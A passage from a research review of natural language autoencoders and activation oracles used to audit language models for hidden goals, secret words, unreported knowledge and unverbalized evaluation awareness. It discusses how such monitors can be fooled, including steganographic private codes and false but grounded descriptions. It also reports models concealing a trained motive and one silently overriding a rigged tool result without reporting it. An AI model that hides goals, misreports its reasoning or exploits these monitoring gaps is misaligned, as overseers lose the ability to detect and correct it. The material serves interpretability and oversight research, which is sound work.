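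| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the motive, which no earlier tool had reliably allowed |
| Documents from the first stage only, including the invented study | No benefit, because searching worked well by itself |
| Everything | More wins |

SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of separate odd behaviours that agents found.

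Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from earlier work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this rubric undervalued evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause accepting it and adjusted the rubric until the resulting grades matched their own on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools such as the NLA.

The bigger difficulty is that both parts of the NLA began as copies of the target. The NLA's own training data contained nothing about the invented study, but the verbalizer came from a model already trained on the documents. Given an activation from a recipe with chocolate in it, the verbalizer might have detected the chocolate and supplied "known reward model biases" from its own weights. This is the "Norway" problem again, except that the explainer's weights now contain the secret.

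Some of the evidence points to reading. The relevant descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where previous research had found features for reward-model bias. They also appeared on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", which don't mention chocolate or any other bias. An NLA trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the idea of reward-model bias, which fits previous findings that the idea is detectable only in earlier layers. If the verbalizer were only reproducing what it had learned from the documents, the choice of layer should matter less. It could still matter if activations from some layers are better at triggering recall of the documents.

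Researchers could test this further by giving activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still mentioned known biases, it would be supplying the idea itself. They could also start an NLA from the ordinary Haiku and apply it to the fine-tuned one, as Torrielli and colleagues did with secret words. That NLA would not have been trained on text about the study, so it could name the study only by reading the activations.

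For some purposes the answer doesn't matter. The verbalizer's knowledge of the study came from the target's weights, so an auditor who sees it learns something true about the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge already in the model. That interpretation doesn't imply that the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

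### Knowledge that a model has but does not report

Models can also fail to report something that nobody trained them to hide. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" had appeared.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found some.

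Finding the faulty data supports the diagnosis, but the researchers might have looked for it because of the switching alone. The NLA's early mentions of Russian are harder to explain by inversion, because the text contained no obvious clue at that point. But they aren't conclusive, because Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from early versions of Claude, so the verbalizer may have been trained on the same faulty data and made the same inference.

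Bazzani and Mossing tested unreported knowledge more systematically. They chose three facts about a writer that could help a model predict the next word but that chat models probably don't learn to report:

- the age group of a blogger, out of three
- the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, out of three
- the native language of someone writing in English, out of nine

They asked Qwen3-8B to name each fact, using 32 wordings of the question. Qwen read either the document itself or only an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen did better with the descriptions.

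This result is striking because most text-only baselines do at least as well as the explainer. Here the same model is the reader in both conditions, and the descriptions leave out most of the document. The documents do contain the answers, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when reading them directly. The NLA therefore helps by making information easier to use, which is one of the two meanings of privileged information that Pimentel and colleagues' proof did not rule out.

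The advantage may not come from Qwen's activations, however. Bazzani and Mossing followed the original NLA recipe, in which the verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries of text. For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries, with a prompt that suggested features such as genre, style and register. Such training could teach a verbalizer to recover the text and then comment on its style as a stronger model would. A useful control would be to train Qwen on the same summaries with the text as input, then compare its descriptions with the NLA's.

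A model may also use steps in a calculation without writing them down. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, applied NLAs to maths problems that the target had to answer without written reasoning. In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing made Qwen reply with only a number, ran the NLA on the last token before the answer, and asked a language model whether the description mentioned a suitable technique, such as "using Vieta's formula".

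The judge checked only that the technique was plausible for the problem and the answer, so this test can't show that Qwen used it. An explainer that recovered an equation from the activations could suggest Vieta's formula, which relates an equation's coefficients to its solutions, even if Qwen had guessed or solved the equation another way. Bazzani and Mossing call the test a simple proxy.

A case from Claude Opus 4.6 has better support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate analysis, which traced how much features contributed to the output, also found that Claude had computed a number ending in 91 while reading the problem and had relied on it more than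 on the tool's result. The verbalizer could probably have solved the problem itself, but the feature analysis didn't depend on the verbalizer.

### Explainers that learn to keep the secret

Bersia and Gaintseva found that explainers trained on the suspect model's own activations did not do best on their secret-word versions of Qwen3-8B, contrary to what an auditor might expect. They trained a separate oracle for each version, then compared three kinds of oracle on the models that hint at a word without saying it. The results below are for models fine-tuned only on the secret-word task.

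| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the exact word (%) | Named the word or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had particular trouble with "leaf". The middle row is the important control, because the last two rows would be about equal if training on any secret-keeping model simply made oracles worse. On models that refuse to give hints, all the oracles did badly and the differences were smaller.

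In another check, one model hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Oracles that failed were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor couldn't use low confidence as a warning.

The word was still in the activations, since the oracle trained on the original Qwen could name it. It also seems to have reached the failing oracles, because a linear probe could identify it from their internal states, although the probe may again have learned to recognize each model by some other quirk. Better evidence is that the oracle partly recovered its ability to report the word when Bersia and Gaintseva undid the training of some of its middle layers. Undoing training can't add information to the target's activations, so the word must already have been available to the oracle.

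It is less clear why the oracles behave this way. One possibility is that the secret word leaves a trace in every activation the oracle trains on. A trace that is always present doesn't help predict which answer is correct, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. An oracle that begins as a copy of the secret-keeping model could also inherit its tendency to avoid saying the word.

In the reward-model audit, by contrast, an explainer that began as a copy of the suspect model revealed what that model had learned to conceal. The two experiments used different kinds of explainer and different secrets, and nobody has tried both kinds of explainer on the same model. Until someone does, an auditor has reason to use an explainer trained on a version of the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, at least alongside one trained on the suspect model.

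### A belief that changes with the prompt

A Taboo model has the same secret in every conversation. Auditors would also like to detect states that come and go, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gives researchers a label for each conversation, which they normally lack.

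When the system prompt reminded the model of its identity, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to 14.8% of those in a collection of real users' conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt also announced an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues took activations from before the sign appeared and asked oracles, trained on the original Qwen, whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They measured how strongly each oracle favoured one option over the other, averaging over both orders of the options to correct for position bias. The oracles could not reliably predict which answers would contain the sign.

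Ten linear probes and 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, were no more reliable. Because every method failed, the result doesn't show that the oracles missed something readable. The model may not have settled on a belief by the time the researchers took the activations. It may also have learned to use the sign to mark text that looks like an exam, whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. The sign appeared on nearly every exam question but on few harmful requests.

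## Does rebuilding the activation from a description show that the description is true?

The experiments so far compared descriptions with something outside them, such as a planted secret or the input text. An NLA's descriptions can be scored without such a reference. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Instead, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and Anthropic counts the description as good if the result is close to the original. This looks like a check on the description, because a description unrelated to the activation should not help rebuild it.

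### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the target model. One stays frozen and supplies the activations. For the Claude NLAs in their main evaluations, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt gives it the role of a researcher studying activation vectors and asks for four or five text snippets describing one vector. The activation is rescaled to a fixed length and replaces a special token in the prompt.

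The third copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ the estimate, training tries to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two vectors.

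Without training, a copy of the target can't do either job, and as a verbalizer it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start using Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. For a snippet that broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Opus listed the unfinished title, the formal style of the chronicle and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe. Opus made these sensible guesses from the text, without access to the target's activations. The verbalizer therefore learns what a description of a model's thoughts looks like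 from Opus's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning follows, and each update has five steps:

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers take an activation from it.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate.
4. The verbalizer's weights change to make descriptions with low error more likely.
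5. The reconstructor's weights change to bring its estimates closer to the original.

The verbalizer also pays a penalty for drifting from the style it learned in the warm start. Leaving out a rescaling of the error, the reward for a description is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the verbalizer writes strings that the warm-started version would almost never have written, KL grows and the reward falls. The penalty keeps the descriptions in readable English, since the error term rewards any text from which the activation can be rebuilt accurately.

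Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Like theirs, it has a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a warm start and a KL penalty.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

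Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect recovery gives 1.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the target produced A = (0.8, 0.6) from a text about a novelist and B = (0.8, −0.6) from a recipe. Their mean is (0.8, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.6² = 0.36 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.3) for A and (0.8, −0.3) for B, each squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, so

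FVE = 1 − 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.75

The Claude NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning, so 0.75 would be a good score. But the verbalizer could reach 0.75 by conveying only that one text is about a writer and the other is about food, even if it called a Norwegian novelist a Danish poet.

The activation could also have a third number, which is +0.1 when the target suspects a test and −0.1 when it doesn't, with each value occurring half the time for both topics. The average squared distance from the mean then rises to 0.37. If the descriptions convey everything else perfectly but always get the suspicion backwards, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the FVE is 0.89. Leaving the suspicion out would give 0.97. Training would therefore favour omitting the suspicion over getting it backwards, but only slightly, and an auditor who saw a score of 0.89 would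 have no reason to suspect that the most important claim was always wrong.

A high FVE shows that the description as a whole depends on the activation. The reconstructor receives only the description, so if the verbalizer ignored the activation, the FVE could be no higher than 0. But a high FVE doesn't show which of the description's claims depend on the activation, or whether those claims are true.

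### Hidden codes and copied text

The verbalizer could also score well without describing anything, by developing a code that only the reconstructor can interpret. Researchers call this steganography. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

To look for subtler codes, they rewrote finished descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French should destroy a code that depends on exact wording or order but preserve the meaning. All three lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow as training went on. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as expected when information is lost.

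Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions had the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to lost information too, and they are probably right. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the lost information may have come from false claims.

These tests are good evidence against codes based on wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar check on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, in which reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked. But neither test can detect a code that consists of false claims, and Dingeto found such codes in a small synthetic setting. If a verbalizer and reconstructor used "Danish" for Norwegians and "Norwegian" for Danes, a French translation would preserve the wrong nationality, and the reconstructor would rebuild the activation just as accurately.

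Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Call the verbalizer V and the reconstructor R, and let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "Danish" and "Norwegian". Build a second NLA whose verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and whose reconstructor undoes σ before it starts. Then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

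Given the same activation, the two NLAs always return the same vector, so their reconstruction scores are identical, but their descriptions would give a reader opposite beliefs about people's nationality. So no FVE, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps. Both halves of an NLA start as models already trained on English, and the KL penalty discourages odd usage, so a consistent swap of nationalities would be surprising. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction could still correlate with usefulness to a reader among the NLAs that training does produce.

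The other shortcut is to copy the input word for word, so that the reconstructor could process it much as the target did and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that full copying is impossible in their setup because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts, though they do see the verbalizer quote some sentences verbatim. They suggest that with so little room, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

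But an NLA can score well by copying only a short piece of the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested a variant of their NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA, and its FVE was about 0.8. This led them to train a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so most of the variant's score was available from those tokens alone. An FVE of 0.64 is also within the range of the Claude NLAs, although the comparison is loose because Bazzani and Mossing worked with Qwen3-8B. They don't consider the copying a major problem at present, since the variant did about as well as the standard NLA on most of their other tests.

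### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction rewards true descriptions, an NLA that starts out writing false ones should either learn to write true ones or score badly. Zhang and Turner, whose results Denamganaï cites, tested this by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start in each experiment.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 updates, about an eighth of the run. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and uses up part of a 150-token limit.

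Next they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Training removed this almost as easily. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 updates and 0.6% after 200. At the end it appeared in 2 of 1,000, and neither showed any affection for it. These two results count in favour of NLAs, since they show that training removes material unconnected to the activation.

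For the third experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify what mattered in each text and then write related but entirely false statements. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, later compared the NLAs' claims with 1,000 texts that the NLAs had not been trained on. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody knows whether it is true of the activation.

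| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions slightly more plausible and the ordinary ones much less plausible.

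This is close to a control task for NLAs. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on arbitrary labels to measure how much of a high score came from the probe itself, and the false descriptions serve a similar purpose. The counterpart of selectivity is the advantage of starting from true descriptions, which is only 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. The analogy is imperfect because Claude's false statements were not arbitrary. They kept to the general theme of the text, and Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly. A stricter control would pair each activation with a description of an unrelated text.

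Zhang and Turner draw two explanations from those two exceptions. The first is that a few true fragments are enough to reconstruct the activation well. NLA descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and removing that paragraph damages reconstruction far more than removing the rest. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, the resulting NLA reached 0.67. If this explanation is right, most of a description's content hardly affects the score.

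The other explanation is that the false claims carry information because they vary with the text. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat the villages as a sign of such a text. The claim would then be false but still grounded, since it depends on the activation. Both explanations could hold at once, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Deleting the false claims from finished descriptions and checking whether FVE falls could do so.

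These results come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and from 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's standard recipe for that model uses 100,000. The ordinary NLA also scored slightly below the 0.75 that Anthropic obtained. More data might correct more of the false claims, or a more capable verbalizer might describe texts more accurately from the start. But one case is enough to show that an FVE of about 0.7 is compatible with descriptions that are almost entirely false.

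### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem would remain even if every claim about the text were accurate. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs enough information to identify it, but doesn't need information about what the activation does in the model.

In their example, a description links an activation to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the state by its associated vocabulary. The second half gives the state's purpose, which is what an auditor wants to know. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second half leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only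 to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers suspected that it had worked out "Texas" along the way. They replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed this way. "The Lone Star State" might identify the same feature as well as "the state where Dallas is", so there is no reason to expect a higher reconstruction score for the second phrase, even though only that phrase gives a clue to how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

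The argument is convincing for claims about purpose, but identifying an activation and describing it overlap more than the example suggests. If the target suspects a test and its activation encodes that suspicion, then "the model suspects a test" does both. Leaving that statement out would make the reconstruction worse, as in the three-number example. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's role can change the reconstruction. But they argue that the verbalizer is scored on the resulting vector, so a false statement that produces the same vector gets the same score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims about the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text are the ones closest to it on average, and that nobody ran the test on claims about what the model was doing.

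Denamganaï directly measured the gap between identifying and describing. The experiment took one activation from near the end of each of a set of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of the conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote as many as eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. Another model, the judge, had to pick out the true account using either the NLA's description or the transcript. In an easier version, the wrong options were true accounts of *other* conversations.

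The table shows the average share of wrong options that the judge ranked below the true one, for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Chance is 0.5. The last column is a control in which the judge received the description or transcript of a different conversation.

| What the judge read | Against accounts of other conversations | Against false copies | Against false copies, wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
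| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The descriptions usually showed which conversation the activation came from, but they did little to distinguish a true account from a false copy. They closed 12% of the gap between the control score and a perfect score, while the transcript closed 99.7%. With Gemma-3-12B, the descriptions closed about a quarter of that gap.

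The verbalizer may be responsible for only part of the shortfall. A linear probe on the same activations closed only 17% of the distance, so a single activation may hold few of the details that distinguish the accounts. The transcript's near-perfect score is also partly a result of the experiment's design, because a model reading the transcript had filtered the false copies. Every account was about the conversation, so the experiment doesn't test claims about the target's reasoning.

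A hidden code might also explain why the descriptions helped the judge so little. To check, Denamganaï used reconstructors as judges, having them turn the description and each account into vectors and then comparing the vectors. On Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did as well as Qwen's own, so the Qwen pair doesn't seem to share a useful hidden code. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor closed 12 points more of the distance than Qwen's did, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. But Qwen's reconstructor did better than Gemma's when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and even Gemma's own reconstructor was far from perfect.

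### Whether descriptions improve as reconstruction does

The best argument for trusting reconstruction is that performance on tasks with predictable answers improved as FVE rose during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this when they tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activations would encode. If the training objective rewarded reconstruction regardless of what the descriptions meant, there would be no obvious reason for the two to rise together.

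Some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability after the warm start. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the writing got worse. The link between FVE and informativeness also looks weaker when models are compared. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks, although differences between the models themselves could explain this.

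Šekrst and Geld's argument is also compatible with more informative descriptions. A description that narrows down the possible activations will help a reader guess facts about the text, such as a user's occupation, even if it is wrong about how the model uses those facts.

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs past the early gains. Results on all their evaluations improved dramatically in the first 100 updates. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts, but stopped improving at judging whether a misleading hint had caused an answer. They got worse at mentioning plausible techniques for maths problems and at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving.

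Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that does more to rebuild the vector. The period of a book may be worth including while the descriptions are still crude, but later in training, a quotation from the last line may do more to rebuild the vector with the same number of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained verbalizers to answer questions. The warm-start version sometimes beat versions that had been through reinforcement learning. Someone who keeps training an NLA for as long as its FVE rises could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool than they had after the first 100 updates.

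## How many of the individual claims are true, and how many depend on the activation?

A reconstruction score rates a description as a whole, but readers need to know which of its claims to believe. A typical NLA description makes several claims about a text's theme, the people in it and the words it ends with, and some can be right while others are wrong. Researchers have checked these claims by comparing them with the text and by changing them to see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

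### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out every claim that the text could confirm or refute and judge whether the text supported it. They describe Haiku's verdicts as generally reliable, with some mistakes. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give the results as percentages:

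| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64 |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28 |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24 |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. But more than a third of the claims about themes were also unsupported, so reading only for themes reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

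Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for ways to judge a claim's reliability without checking the text. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token's description also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so in their audits they give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens.

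Ten descriptions that agree are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because they come from overlapping contexts and the same verbalizer. A verbalizer can also repeat the same wrong answer. One of the NLAs that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested often named "book" for models that were hiding a different word. Counting how often a claim also appears for unrelated texts would help identify such errors.

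The other check was to delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a claim that has nothing to do with the activation should not make it worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy in individual transcripts to identify which claims were false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims.

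Redundancy is one likely reason. If a description mentions Korea, the Joseon dynasty and a royal court, the reconstructor can work from any two of them, so deleting a true claim may barely worsen the reconstruction.

### Mostly unsupported and still informative

Lek and colleagues separated three qualities of a description that a single score would mix together. They gave each to a separate judge, in every case the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and limited what each judge could see:

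- The utility judge sees the description and a question, but not the text.
- The source-support judge sees the description and the text, splits the description into claims, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge sees only the description and counts unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

The utility judge did three tasks. It answered 12 sets of questions about properties of the text, such as topic, sentiment and tense. It picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. For conversations with a chatbot, it predicted whether the target model had answered, refused or asked for clarification. The table shows the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The score for predicting the reply is F1 averaged over the three types of reply.

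| Target model | Questions about the text (%) | True continuation (%) | Type of reply (F1, %) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of tokens in those claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

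More than three quarters of the claims lacked support in every case, yet a reader given only the description could almost always pick the right continuation. One example helps explain how. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA for Qwen gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. These names are all wrong, and they contradict each other. But someone who read the description would learn that the text reveals a person's real name, and that it probably ends with an unusual surname containing "ell".

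The description is informative partly because it puts wrong names into a correct frame. The wrong names also resemble the right one, so they narrow down the possibilities even though a fact-checker would reject them all. Similarly, naming the wrong Korean king still suggests Korean history. Readers can use such errors without special knowledge if they treat the description as a hint about the text and don't rely on its details.

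Picking the true continuation may require little more than the topic and the last few words. A harder test is the one in which Lek and colleagues swapped the descriptions of similar texts, such as the two about Alice, Bob and a book. Their measure, which they call hard-negative separation, is

separation = log [ P(correct answer | right description) / P(correct answer | description of the similar text) ]

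Each of the 658 pairs has one question, with the two texts' differing answers as the options. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 80% with the right description and 20% with the other one, the ratio is 4 and the separation is log 4, or about 1.39. A description that mentioned only what the two texts had in common would score 0.

The ratio typically rose from between 2 and 3 after the warm start to between 3 and 11 during reinforcement learning. Most of the separation came from the wrong description lowering the probability of the correct answer, and less from the right description raising it. Much of this imbalance comes from using a logarithm, because it appears even when each description points equally strongly to the answer for its own text. In the example, the judge is at 50% without a description. The right description raises that to 80%, multiplying it by 1.6, while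 the wrong one lowers it to 20%, dividing it by 2.5.

This result is more favourable than Denamganaï's, where the descriptions did little to distinguish true accounts of a conversation from false copies. Both tests use closely matched material, but the questions about Lek and colleagues' pairs included several kinds, some evaluative, so knowing a broad property such as a text's tone may sometimes be enough to answer them. Denamganaï's false copies change one or two claims, and a description that omits those claims doesn't help the judge identify the true account.

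Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models with the standard method and tracked them as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index measures writing defects. These rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to around 1.5, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by no more than 11 percentage points from an already high level. Most of the rise in the index therefore probably reflects worse writing. The correlations also come from successive checkpoints of the same training runs. FVE rises during training, so anything else that rises steadily will correlate with it.

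The increase in unsupported claims still matters because it fits the drop in accuracy that Zhang and Turner saw during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Larger or more capable target models may be less affected, though the studies also used different judges and texts, which could also explain the difference. In these studies, training for better reconstruction didn't remove the false claims.

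### Flipping one claim at a time

A fact-checker can't tell whether the reconstructor makes any use of a claim. To test that, Dingeto replaced one claim in a description with a false or different alternative, left everything else alone and ran the reconstructor again. The score is the similarity between the original activation and the rebuilt one, rescaled so that 0 is the similarity expected from an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect. If z is the description and z′ is the same description with claim c flipped, then

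grounding of c = score(z) − score(z′)

Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if the score drops by more than a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

Some of the tests used a small artificial world in which the truth is known exactly. Every story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small language model learned to predict these stories, and an NLA learned to describe the model's activations. Each activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two.

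In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA described her as being at the market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94.

| Claim | True of the story? | Drop in score when flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Market | No, forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Mirror | No, compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
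| Paint | No, juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Shell | No, bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

No claim in this description is both true and grounded. Dingeto trained another version of the target to keep such facts readable, and an NLA for that version did produce true and grounded claims. It correctly said that the same story takes place in a forest, and flipping "forest" lowered the score by 0.32.

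"Shell" is invented and has no effect on the score. "Market" is more troubling because it is false, yet the reconstruction depends on it. An auditor who treated a drop in the score as a sign of truth would trust "market" and doubt "Mia".

"Mia" also shows a limit of Dingeto's measure, which tests whether the reconstruction depends on the claim. The stories use 20 names, and the NLAs named the right one in 44% to 96% of stories, depending on the training run, so they must usually have read it from the activation. In this case the reconstructor made little use of the name. An auditor usually wants to know whether the claim depends on the activation, and a more direct test of that would be to give the verbalizer a different activation and check whether the claim changes.

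### Private codes

Dingeto calls words like "market" private codes if only the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer can use them. They work like the swapped "Danish" and "Norwegian" in the earlier example, except that private codes arose in training. "Paint" is the clearest example. The activity comes later in the story than the point where the activation was taken, so the word can't be a report of it, but the verbalizer and reconstructor can still use that part of the sentence to convey something else.

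All five standard training runs in the artificial world developed codes. In the affected parts of the template, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

To expose the codes, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had no prior exposure to the verbalizer's output. If "market" is a private code, this reconstructor would still interpret it as an ordinary market. The word would then be no more useful for rebuilding an activation from a forest story than the name of any other wrong place, so flipping it should make little difference. As predicted, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%.

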